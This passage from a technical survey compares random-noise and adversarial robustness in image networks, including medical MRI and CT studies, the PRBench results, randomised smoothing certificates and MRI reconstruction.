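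*Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) gives less direct evidence on the relation. It describes networks with random noise added to their internal activations, shaped to match the way activations vary when the input changes. Noise modelled on responses to Gaussian input noise protected against white-box attacks about as well as noise modelled on responses to the attacks themselves, though slightly less well for small perturbations. Noise modelled on responses to other everyday image changes gave some protection, but less. This points to a special connection between attacks and Gaussian noise, rather than distortions in general.

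*A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) describes the errors differently. It studies a defence that adds noise to an attacked image to try to move it back to the right side of the boundary. According to its analysis, the defence works if the errors form thin filaments around the image and fails if they fill large balls. A half-space would also be difficult, because if an attack has moved the image just past a flat boundary, slightly more than half of all noise draws leave it among the errors. Measuring how often noise restores the right answer would therefore be another way to test the flatness assumption.

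Tit and Furon (2024), in *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, use attacks to estimate error rates in noise when those rates are too low to measure by plain sampling. The method draws extra samples around a region of errors found by an attack, then weights the samples to correct for the extra sampling. They acknowledge that the estimate depends on how good the attack is, and that the method cannot handle images as large as those in ImageNet.

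### What an error rate in noise implies

A measurable error rate in noise, such as 1% or 0.1%, is good evidence that a network has adversarial examples nearby. This follows from a theorem for noisy images, but for clean images it is an inference from the networks that Ford and colleagues tested. That inference can fail, as it did for the MNIST network. Ford and colleagues add that if the aim is security, the errors in noise are already enough to show that the network is not secure.

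Even when the boundary is flat, finding no errors in noise does not rule out a nearby adversarial example. After 1,000 draws without an error at $s = 0.1$, the true error rate could still be about 0.3%, which would put the nearest error at a distance of 0.27. A million draws without an error would raise that distance only to 0.45. On a CIFAR-10 image, a change of length 0.45 spread evenly over all values would shift each one by about two grey levels out of 256.

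Without the assumption of a flat boundary, a low error rate in noise does not guarantee any minimum distance to the nearest error, because a tiny ball of errors can lie arbitrarily close to the image and noise will almost never land in it. Even very simple models can do well on nearly all perturbations and badly on the worst one. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proves this for linear regression on Gaussian data. Requiring a model to predict well under all but a fixed small share of random perturbations adds error that vanishes as the number of dimensions grows, but the added error does not vanish if the model must predict well under every perturbation of the same size.

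## Medical networks trained on one kind of distortion and tested on another

On CIFAR-10 photographs, noise training helped somewhat against attacks, and adversarial training helped considerably against noise. The transfer looks more one-sided in medical images. Noise training gave almost no protection against attacks on spine MRI, while adversarial training raised average accuracy under common corruptions on most of the small medical images that researchers tried. None of these medical studies reports how an adversarially trained network performs on random noise alone, so the best evidence for that comparison still comes from photographs.

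### Noise training on lumbar disk MRI

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Study of Convolutional Neural Network for Lumbar Disk Shape Reconstruction*, trained networks to outline the disks of the lower spine, whose shape helps doctors judge degeneration. They used one MRI slice from each of 100 patients and held out 20 patients for testing. They cropped the five disks in each slice into separate images of 128 by 128 pixels. The networks produce a segmentation of the disk and a contour of 176 points.

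Because 80 patients are few, the researchers built statistical models of disk shape and used them to warp the real training images into 640,000 artificial ones. They made three such training sets, which allow 3, 5 or 10 main directions of shape variation. On each set they trained networks in several ways:

- Ordinary training used clean images only.
- Noise training took half of the loss from clean images and half from images with uniform random noise of up to 0.07 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.
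- Adversarial training took half of the loss from clean images and half from images attacked with 20 steps of PGD, also with a limit of 0.07 per pixel.

They then attacked every network with up to 100 steps of white-box PGD. The table gives the average Dice score of the segmentation at each attack strength, which is the largest change allowed to any pixel.

| Shape variation | Training | Clean | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
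|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 directions | Ordinary | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 3 directions | Noise | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 3 directions | Adversarial | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| 10 directions | Ordinary | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 10 directions | Noise | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 10 directions | Adversarial | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

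A strength of 0.03 is about 8 grey levels out of 256, and it was enough to ruin the ordinary networks' segmentations. Noise training raised the Dice score by about 0.01 at strength 0.01 on all three training sets. At strength 0.03, it raised the score by 0.03 on the two sets in the table and by 0.09 on the set with 5 directions, where the score still only reached 0.39. Chen and colleagues conclude that noise training did not improve robustness, which is fair because the gains were too small to matter in practice.

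Adversarial training kept the score above 0.85 at the same strength. It lowered the score on clean scans by 0.018 with 10 directions and by less than 0.01 on the other two sets. These decreases are uncertain because there were 20 test patients and no repeated training runs, although the score fell on all three sets.

The half-space formula suggests why noise training did so little. Uniform noise of up to 0.07 has a standard deviation of 0.04. If noise training had reduced the chance of such noise changing a pixel's label to 1 in 1,000, and the decision boundary were flat, the nearest error would be about 0.125 away. But an attack that moves all 16,384 pixels by 0.01 has a length of 1.28, ten times that distance, so it could cross the boundary even if much of the change did not point toward it. Noise training can move errors about 0.1 away, as it did for Kindermans and Staats, but attacks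 with the usual per-pixel limits reach much farther.

Chen and colleagues did not test any of their networks on random noise, so their experiment can't show whether training on noise made the networks more robust to it, or whether adversarial training would have done so too.

They did test transfer between attacks on the two outputs, the segmentation and the contour. With 10 directions and an attack strength of 0.07, the ordinary network's contour had a Dice score of 0.14. Training only on attacks against the segmentation raised this to 0.83, the same as training on attacks against the contour. Transfer in the other direction was poor. Training only on attacks against the contour left the segmentation's score at 0.18, compared with 0.80 for training on attacks against the segmentation.

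Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, also found that robustness transferred between tasks. Their network looks for faint inserts in CT images of a plastic test object, rates how confident a human viewer would be that an insert is there, and locates it. Training against attacks on the confidence rating cut the success of a strong white-box attack on that rating from 52% to 7%, and also made the location harder to attack with FGSM. They added no random noise, but they scanned the object at eight radiation doses, and CT images are noisier at low doses. Adversarial training made no statistically significant difference to how well the network detected and located the inserts. The network had trained on scans from all these doses, so this is evidence that adversarial training did no harm on ordinary scans,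 but little evidence about its effect on unfamiliar noise.

### Robust and nonrobust features

Adversarial training may help against other distortions by changing which patterns in an image a network relies on. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on five datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images. The datasets contain tissue slides, chest X-rays, retina scans, abdominal CT slices and breast ultrasound.

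A feature here is any pattern in the image correlated with a class. It is robust if it still indicates the right class after the worst perturbation within a stated limit, which was 4/255 per pixel, or 4 grey levels. It is nonrobust if such a perturbation can make it indicate a different class. The outline of a kidney would be a robust feature, because changing each pixel by at most 4 grey levels can't redraw it. A faint texture that people can't see may be nonrobust and still be a real property of kidney scans.

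To find out whether nonrobust features carry useful information, Mouton and colleagues used a procedure that Ilyas and colleagues had devised for photographs:

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. For each training image that it classifies correctly, pick a class at random and use PGD to perturb the image until the network gives that class as its answer.
3. Label the perturbed image with the randomly chosen class.
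4. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels, and test it on clean images with their correct labels.

The new training set looks to a radiologist like ordinary scans with the wrong labels. The robust features no longer match the labels; only the faint patterns that PGD added do. If the new network does better than chance on clean scans, those patterns must also occur in real scans of the corresponding class.

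It did so on all five datasets. On PathMNIST, the tissue slides, it reached 59.2% balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes), compared with 11% for guessing. On PneumoniaMNIST, the chest X-rays, it reached 81.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. Ordinary networks can therefore gain accuracy by using patterns that an attacker can easily reverse.

Mouton and colleagues used adversarial training to obtain networks that rely mainly on robust features. Their loss function adds a penalty to the usual loss when the network's output for an attacked image differs from its output for the clean one. They tested the networks with AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, at the same limit of 4/255. Accuracy was nearly 0% for ordinary networks on every dataset and 57% to 74% for adversarially trained ones.

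### Accuracy under common corruptions

The networks in these tests had not trained on any of the distortions in MedMNIST-C, a version of the test images with common corruptions such as Gaussian noise, blur, contrast change and JPEG compression. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent for the two datasets where it fell most on clean images.

| Dataset | Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Average under corruptions |
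|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | Ordinary | 88.6 | near 0 | 24.9 |
| PathMNIST | Adversarial | 76.1 | 57.5 | 45.8 |
| OctMNIST (retina scans) | Ordinary | 82.9 | near 0 | 27.7 |
| OctMNIST (retina scans) | Adversarial | 72.6 | 59.0 | 60.9 |

On the retina scans, corruptions reduced the ordinary network's accuracy almost to the 25% expected from guessing among four classes, while the adversarially trained network lost only 12 points. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images by 2 to 12 points across the five datasets, including 10 points on retina scans and 12 on tissue slides.

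Adversarial training gave the best accuracy under corruptions on four of the five datasets. The exception was PneumoniaMNIST, where even the network trained only on nonrobust features held up well under corruptions. Features that fail under attack can evidently still work under everyday distortions, as a simple calculation also shows.

In a set of grey images of 32 by 32 pixels, one class might carry a faint checkerboard, with alternate pixels raised and lowered by 0.01. A network can detect this pattern by adding up the pixel values with alternating signs, which gives a score of $0.01 \times 1{,}024$, or about 10.2.

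- An attacker who moves every pixel by 4/255 against the pattern lowers the score by 16.1, which reverses it.
- Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel changes the score by $0.1 \times \sqrt{1{,}024} = 3.2$ in a typical draw. It reverses the score in fewer than one draw in 1,000, although it is ten times as strong as the pattern.
- A blur that averages neighbouring pixels removes the pattern completely.

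The checkerboard is a nonrobust feature that tolerates heavy noise but disappears under a slight blur. Mouton and colleagues average their MedMNIST-C results over both kinds of distortion and do not report them separately, so their gains could come mostly from blur and compression, with little from noise. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding average combined a large gain under noise with a large loss under severe contrast change.

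Mouton and colleagues reduced the images to 32 by 32 pixels, which also limits the result. For greyscale images of that size, the factor of $\sqrt{d}$ between random and worst-case changes is only 32, far smaller than for a full-size scan. The researchers expect similar trends at higher resolution but have not tested this. They also did not train on the corruptions themselves, which they acknowledge might narrow the gap between the two kinds of network.

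### Contrast changes

Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, separately tested the effect of changing the contrast of test images. They trained classifiers on chest X-rays, mammograms and lung ultrasound, with five networks for each method. They measured performance by the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true outcomes, where lower is better.

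As on CIFAR-10, adversarial training alone did not protect the X-ray or ultrasound classifiers from contrast changes, which they had not seen in training. Ordinary networks were also sensitive to these changes. Networks trained on altered contrast handled them much better on X-rays but were more vulnerable to attacks.

Martínez-Martínez and colleagues therefore combined the two. Their method trains the network to classify attacked images correctly and penalizes it when its outputs for the clean, attacked and contrast-altered versions of an image differ. On X-rays, the method came within 3 to 5 points of adversarial training under the stronger attacks and kept a low Brier score after the contrast change. On ultrasound, its accuracy stayed above 70% under the strongest attack, but it did worse on clean images than adversarial training alone.

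At most attack strengths, adversarial training improved accuracy on attacked mammograms by no more than about 5 percentage points over ordinary training. The researchers used a very small perturbation limit when training on mammograms, so this is a weak test of what adversarial training can do, but it does show that a network can be adversarially trained and still gain little robustness.

### Random noise tested directly

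*PRBench* (2025) compares training methods separately on random noise and adversarial attacks, using 229 networks and seven datasets, none of them medical. The noise tests try 100 random perturbations of each image. They include only images that the network classifies correctly without noise, while the attack tests include all images.

This choice matters a lot because adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. The table gives the benchmark's results, in percent, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under uniform noise. Values in the columns for all images are the published score multiplied by the clean accuracy, so they leave out the few images that the model classifies correctly only with noise.

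| Training | Clean | Noise up to 0.03, images correct when clean | Noise up to 0.03, all images | Noise up to 0.12, images correct when clean | Noise up to 0.12, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9 | 97.6 | 92.6 | 47.1 | 44.6 |
| Uniform noise | 94.2 | 99.1 | 93.3 | 70.5 | 66.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 93.3 | 99.4 | 92.8 | 85.3 | 79.6 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8 | 99.6 | 83.5 | 94.9 | 79.5 |

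*PRBench* concludes that adversarial training improves accuracy under random noise "for free" and outperforms noise training. That holds when robustness is measured by how often noise turns a right answer into a wrong one. But a user who wants the most right answers under weak noise would do better with the ordinary network, which classified about 93% of noisy images correctly, than with the adversarially trained network, which classified about 84% correctly.

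Adversarial training does better when the noise is much stronger than in training. All the methods here used a training limit of 8/255, or about 0.03. On test noise at four times that limit, adversarial training raised accuracy over all images from 45% to 80%, about the same as training on Gaussian noise. When the test noise was also Gaussian, with the same nominal limit of 0.12, the adversarially trained network reached 77% accuracy and the Gaussian-trained network reached 66%. This is strong transfer from attacks to noise, but the comparison is slightly unfair to Gaussian training, because a tester who expected noise of 0.12 would normally train on noise of 0.12.

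Training on uniform noise gave almost no protection against adversarial perturbations. Under a 20-step PGD attack, the noise-trained network had an accuracy of 0.05%, compared with 49.5% for the adversarially trained one. This matches the lumbar disk result, which came from different images and a different task.

A more elaborate form of noise training draws 20 noisy copies of each image and concentrates on those with the highest loss. It kept 33.5% accuracy under the same PGD attack, much better than simpler noise training, but 0% under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches with a different objective. PGD had missed the errors, so noise training had not made the network robust to adversarial attacks.

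### Training for noise with the help of attacks

Based on these results, *PRBench* suggests there may be little practical need for methods designed specifically for random noise. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose such a method in *Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Robustness*, and its benchmark scores give some reason to doubt that suggestion. The method runs PGD from several starting points and trains on the error that lies inside the largest region of errors, since noise is more likely to land in a larger region. In the benchmark, it classified 86.4% of clean images correctly, compared with 83.8% for ordinary adversarial training, and about 82% of all images under noise of up to 0.12, compared with 80%. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was about 2 points lower, and it took five times as long to train.

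A newer method gives up more adversarial robustness to gain accuracy under noise. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) generates training perturbations by mixing gradient steps with random ones, and gives slightly less weight to the perturbations with the highest loss. The table compares networks trained this way with networks trained on ordinary PGD perturbations. Clean accuracy differs by less than 2 points in each pair, so it can't explain the other differences.

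| Images and network | Accuracy under PGD: PGD training | Accuracy under PGD: new method | Noise at scale 0.2: PGD training | Noise at scale 0.2: new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 45.8% | 32.5% | 77.0% | 80.6% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-50-2 | 46.5% | 31.9% | 80.0% | 82.2% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 22.5% | 17.5% | 46.9% | 59.8% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-50-2 | 24.0% | 17.3% | 59.0% | 67.1% |

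In all four pairs, the network that did better in noise did worse under attack. This reversal was less consistent for SegNet and UNet on brain MRI.

The loss under attack is more likely to come from the way the method generates perturbations than from its weighting. Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss to the weighting, which keeps the network from concentrating on extreme cases, but when they removed it, accuracy under PGD stayed within about half a point of the weighted version in all four cases.

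Training on single-step FGSM perturbations can make a network much more robust to noise without protecting it against PGD attacks. On CIFAR-10, it raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under noise at scale 0.1 from 49.8% to 88.9%, but the network classified only 0.01% of the test images correctly under PGD.

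## Randomised smoothing: guaranteeing adversarial robustness from accuracy under noise

Randomised smoothing turns accuracy under noise into a guarantee of adversarial robustness. It adds Gaussian noise to an input many times, runs a network on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker must move an image to change that answer. Lecuyer and colleagues had already used the method to train the first certified ImageNet classifier, but with a looser guarantee. Accuracy under noise gives no such guarantee for a network that classifies the input directly. The networks trained on FGSM perturbations did well in noise but failed almost completely under PGD.

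### The vote and its certificate

Let $f$ be a network and $s$ the standard deviation of the noise. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the answer that $f$ gives most often on noisy copies of the input $x$:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \mathbb{P}[f(x + \varepsilon) = c], \quad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, s^2 I).$$

Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling:

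1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and note the most common answer, $A$.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get the answer $A$.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound $p$ on the probability of $A$ that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If $p$ is above 1/2, return $A$ with the certified radius below. Otherwise abstain.

$$R = s\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The smoothed classifier then gives the answer $A$ for every input whose L2 distance from $x$ is less than $R$. The full theorem also uses an upper bound on the probability of the second most common answer. The simpler form assumes the worst case, where one other class has all the remaining probability, $1 - p$. The certificate shows only that the answer stays the same, so a wrong answer can also have a large certified radius.

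With $s = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius is $0.25 \times 2.33$, or 0.58. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the noise has a length of about $0.25 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} = 97$. The classifier therefore has to be accurate under noise about 167 times as long as the largest change that the certificate covers.

### Why the guarantee holds

If an attacker adds a change of length $t$ to the image, the Gaussian cloud of noisy copies keeps its shape and shifts by $t$. The tester knows only that $f$ answers $A$ on at least a share $p$ of the original cloud. The other answers could lie anywhere, so the proof uses the arrangement that leaves the smallest share of $A$ answers after the shift.

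The most damaging places for the other answers are those where the shifted cloud is densest relative to the original one. For two Gaussian clouds with the same $s$, this ratio rises steadily in the direction of the shift and is constant at right angles to it. The worst arrangement therefore puts all the other answers beyond a flat surface perpendicular to the attacker's change. (This is a form of the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which identifies the most powerful test between two hypotheses.) Under that arrangement the probability of $A$ after the shift is

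$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{t}{s}\right),$$

which stays above 1/2 as long as $t$ is less than $s\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. In the example, the probability of $A$ starts at 99%. It is still at least 87% after a change of length 0.3 and at least 63% after a change of 0.5, and the vote could tie at 0.58.

The radius has the same form as the half-space formula of Ford and colleagues, who assumed that a network's boundary was roughly flat. Randomised smoothing does not need that assumption, because a flat boundary is the worst case among all possible networks. The guarantee therefore holds whatever shape the real boundary has.

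Nobody can certify a larger radius from $p$ alone, because for any perturbation longer than the certified radius, some classifier with the same $p$ would change its vote. A particular network's vote may still hold beyond that radius. Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier with a version of PGD that averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. The attack changed the answer on 17% of certified images within 1.5 times the certified radius and on 53% within twice the radius. These figures are lower bounds, because the attack may have missed some perturbations that would change the answer.

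### How the number of samples limits the radius

Even if every noisy copy gets the same answer, a finite sample can't show that $p$ is exactly 1. With $n$ unanimous copies and a permitted failure rate of $a$, the best lower bound is $p = a^{1/n}$. For $a = 0.001$ this gives:

| Noisy copies, all unanimous | Lower bound $p$ | Largest radius | Largest radius at $s$ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50$s$ | 0.38 |
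| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46$s$ | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20$s$ | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81$s$ | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35$s$ | 1.09 |

Increasing the number of noisy copies from 100,000 to a million takes ten times as much computation and extends the largest certifiable radius by only 14%. Certifying one ImageNet image with 100,000 copies took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying the 50,000 ImageNet test images would take over 1,500 GPU-hours, and proposes using a second network to predict the outcome of the vote instead.

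Predicting without a certificate takes much less computation. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker could exploit this with a change slightly shorter than the certified radius. The change can't make another answer win the full vote, but it may bring the vote close enough to a tie that a classifier using few samples abstains.

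### Accuracy on ImageNet in 2019

Certified accuracy at a radius $r$ is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least $r$. Cohen and colleagues measured it on 500 ImageNet images, using a ResNet-50 trained on images with added noise of the same strength as in the vote. Results are in percent, and random guessing would score 0.1%.

| Noise level $s$ | $r$ = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
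|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 19 | 12 |

The zeros appear because the radius cannot exceed $3.81s$. More noise allows larger radii but lowers accuracy at small ones, and accuracy on images without any attack falls from 67% to 44%. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) cites several theoretical results that suggest this kind of trade-off is inherent.

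### Why an ordinary noise test gives no certificate

A certificate for the vote doesn't apply to the network inside it. For the scan with a tiny ball of errors that starts 0.1 away, noise with $s = 0.1$ practically never lands in the ball, so the network classifies all 100,000 noisy copies correctly and the vote has a certified radius of 0.38. The certificate is valid because almost every noisy copy falls outside the ball, even when the input is at its center. But the network on its own is wrong at any point in the ball. DenseNet gave each answer directly, without a vote, so its good score on noisy brain scans doesn't certify its robustness.

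The certificate also requires a value of $p$ for each image, while a noise test usually reports average accuracy over many images. Suppose a network classifies 90% of noisy images correctly at $s = 0.25$. It could be always right on 90% of the images and always wrong on the rest, in which case a vote could have a certified radius of up to 0.95 on those 90%. The same average could also come from being right on 90% of the noise draws for every image, in which case the radius is at most 0.32 everywhere.

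Average accuracy is enough for a weaker guarantee if the classifier always adds noise and answers from a single noisy copy. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, show that a change of length $t$ can lower the average accuracy of such a classifier by at most $2\Phi(t/2s) - 1$. At $s = 0.25$, a change of length 0.1 costs at most 16 percentage points, so a classifier with 90% accuracy under its own noise keeps at least 74%. The attacker must choose the change before the classifier draws the noise. On CIFAR-10, Pinot and colleagues report accuracy above 82% without an attack and at least 45% under L2 changes of up to 0.5. (They define images on a scale from -1 to 1, where a change of 0.5 is equivalent to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.)

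Both guarantees cover only small changes. An L2 radius of 1.0 allows a change of 8 grey levels in each of 1,000 pixels. Spread over a whole 224 by 224 colour image, the radius of 0.58 in the example allows a change of 0.0015 per value, less than half a grey level. Dividing the radius by $\sqrt{d}$ in this way turns an L2 certificate into an L-infinity one. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports that this conversion can give state-of-the-art L-infinity certificates. It also notes that Laplace noise gives certificates for the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels.

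Higher resolution doesn't improve the guarantee against perturbations with a per-pixel limit. If an image has twice as many pixels along each side, averaging every block of four halves the noise, so a classifier can tolerate twice the noise level and the certified radius doubles. But $\sqrt{d}$ also doubles, so the guaranteed change per pixel stays the same.

### A certificate for Rician noise

Researchers do not appear to have published a certificate specifically for Rician noise, but one follows from the 2019 theorem, which allows $f$ to be any function, including one that makes random draws of its own. The Gaussian noise in the real part is the noise in the theorem, and the random imaginary part and the magnitude step can be treated as part of $f$. A vote over copies with simulated Rician noise therefore has the same certified radius, $s\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $p$ is now a lower bound on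 the probability of the winning answer under Rician noise.

This radius is probably too cautious for dark backgrounds. Where the signal is zero, a small change to it hardly alters the Rician distribution, so an attacker gains less there than under Gaussian noise. A certificate that accounted for this could have a larger radius. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) gives a general framework for deriving certificates from other noise distributions, and describes Gaussian noise as "by no means a requirement".

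Only noise that the classifier itself adds counts toward the certificate. The scanner's noise is already in the image when the attacker chooses a change, so the attacker can account for it. A network's accuracy on naturally noisy scans therefore can't replace $p$.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

The vote works only if the underlying network can classify noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists certified accuracies for earlier methods on CIFAR-10 at an L1 radius of 0.5. They range from 10% to 13% for networks trained without noise, barely above guessing, and from 56% to 70% for networks trained with noise. Noise training therefore helps greatly when a vote is used, although it hardly protected the lumbar disk networks without one.

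A tester can also leave the classifier unchanged and put a denoiser in front of it. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) does this with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, and a classifier with 88.6% accuracy on clean ImageNet images. Its experiments suggest that extra denoising steps reduce clean accuracy because each step adds randomness. Denoised images also differ from the photographs the classifier was trained on. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports significantly better certificates after training the classifier to handle this difference.

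In the 2019 results, no single noise level was best at both small and large radii. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2026) addresses this trade-off by letting the noise level vary between images. On ImageNet, the paper reports advantages of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5.

Researchers often summarise such results by the average certified radius, which can be misleading. Raising $p$ from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image adds $0.76s$ to its radius, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 on a hard image adds only $0.25s$. *Average Certified Radius Is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2025) found that existing training methods improved the average while making networks less robust on hard images. The paper recommends reporting the distribution of $p$ over the test set instead, which amounts to a noise test on each image.

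*LipNeXt* (2026) takes a rival approach that needs no noise or sampling. It certifies robustness by limiting how fast the network's output can change with its input, and it improves on earlier networks of this kind by up to 8% at radius 1 on ImageNet. *LipNeXt* argues that smoothing is unsuitable for security-critical uses because up to 0.1% of certificates may be false, and reducing this rate takes many more samples. The first point is fair where a guarantee has to be absolute. The second seems overstated, since when all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, cutting the failure rate from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the largest radius only from $3.81s$ to $3.64s$. A stronger objection is the amount of computation that sampling takes.

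### Certified segmentation of medical images

*Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (Laousy, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) applied smoothing to chest X-rays, skin photographs and colonoscopy images. It builds on *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021), which decides each pixel's label by a separate vote among noisy copies of the image. A pixel gets a certified label only if the tester can be confident, after a statistical correction for testing many pixels at once, that more than 75% of noisy copies agree on that label. This threshold fixes the radius at $0.67s$. Laousy and colleagues used 100 noisy copies per image and cleaned each with a diffusion model trained on everyday photographs.

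The table gives Dice scores for the ResUNet++ network on the JSRT chest X-ray dataset. The last column is the share of pixels in the clavicle results that have no certified label, assuming the printed values are fractions.

| Noise level $s$ | Certified radius | Lungs | Heart | Clavicles | Pixels without a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | none | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 5% |
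| 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 8% |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.28 | 12% |

At the largest radius, certification lowers the Dice score by 7 points on lungs and 65 points on clavicles, which are thin structures that heavy noise and denoising can erase. The true drop is larger because the certified score leaves out pixels without a label, and in the example images many of these lie around the clavicles, where a mistake is likely. On skin lesions, the certified Dice score was 0.85 at radius 0.17 and 0.77 at radius 0.67.

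Laousy and colleagues report that their method far outperformed the 2021 method at high noise, where the earlier method's score for lungs fell to 0.07. But they trained the earlier method's network only on noise of $s = 0.25$ and tested it at $s = 1$. At $s = 0.25$, the earlier method did slightly better than theirs, scoring 0.83 on clavicles compared with 0.78.

The certified changes are much smaller than the attacks in other medical experiments. On an X-ray of 512 by 512 pixels, a change of length 0.67 spread evenly alters each pixel by 0.0013, or a third of a grey level. If intensities run from 0 to 1, the attacks of Paschali and colleagues on brain scans were more than 30 times as large per pixel, so a certificate of this size would not have covered them. Laousy and colleagues left 3D scans and certified classification of medical images to future work.

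Some medical defences use the vote without computing a certificate. *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning* describes MedRDF, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies and reports a confidence score with each diagnosis. MedRDF made existing classifiers of COVID-19 and skin images more robust without retraining. A confidence score alone doesn't guarantee a radius, but if the noise is Gaussian, a tester could get a guaranteed radius by drawing enough copies and computing the lower bound $p$.

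## MRI reconstruction: noise and attacks on the scanner's raw measurements

The classifiers and segmentation networks in the experiments so far received finished images. An MRI scanner records raw measurements, and a neural network can compute the image from them. If that network makes an error, a radiologist may see a torn ligament that the patient does not have. Researchers agree that attacks on the measurements do more harm than random noise of the same size, but they disagree about how severe the harm is and whether networks are more vulnerable to such attacks than the methods they replace.

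### From measurements to an image

The scanner measures Fourier coefficients, each of which describes one wave pattern across the image. An inverse Fourier transform turns a complete set of coefficients into the image. Collecting a complete set takes a long time, so scanners often skip most of them. The usual model is

$$y = Ax + e,$$

where $x$ is the true image with $N$ pixels, $y$ contains the $m$ measurements, $A$ is the Fourier transform restricted to the measured coefficients, and $e$ is the measurement error. Because $m$ is smaller than $N$, many different images fit the same measurements.

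The simplest reconstruction sets the missing coefficients to zero and applies the inverse transform. This zero-filled image is blurred or overlaid with ghost copies of the anatomy. Networks improve on it in several ways:

- A post-processing network, often a UNet, takes the zero-filled image and cleans it up.
- A fully learned network, such as AUTOMAP, also learns the transform from measurements to image.
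- An unrolled network, such as E2E-VarNet, alternates between a learned clean-up step and a data-consistency step, which moves the image back towards agreement with the measurements.

Classical methods use a fixed rule instead of a trained network. For example, total variation (TV) minimisation finds an image with the least change between neighbouring pixels among those that agree with the measurements up to the noise level.

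All these methods output images rather than class labels. Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel (2023) point out in *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering* that results about distances to a decision boundary therefore do not apply. Robustness here depends on amplification, which is how much the reconstructed image changes when the measurements change by a given amount.

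### Worst-case and random amplification

A linear reconstruction multiplies the measurements by a fixed matrix $H$. The singular value decomposition splits the space of measurement errors into $n$ directions at right angles to each other, and $H$ stretches an error along direction $i$ by a factor $\sigma_i$, called a singular value. An attacker puts the whole error into the most sensitive direction, so the worst-case amplification is the largest singular value:

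$$\max_e \frac{\|He\|_2}{\|e\|_2} = \max_i \sigma_i.$$

Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction spreads over all of them. Its amplification is the root mean square of the singular values:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}\|He\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\|e\|_2^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sigma_i^2}.$$

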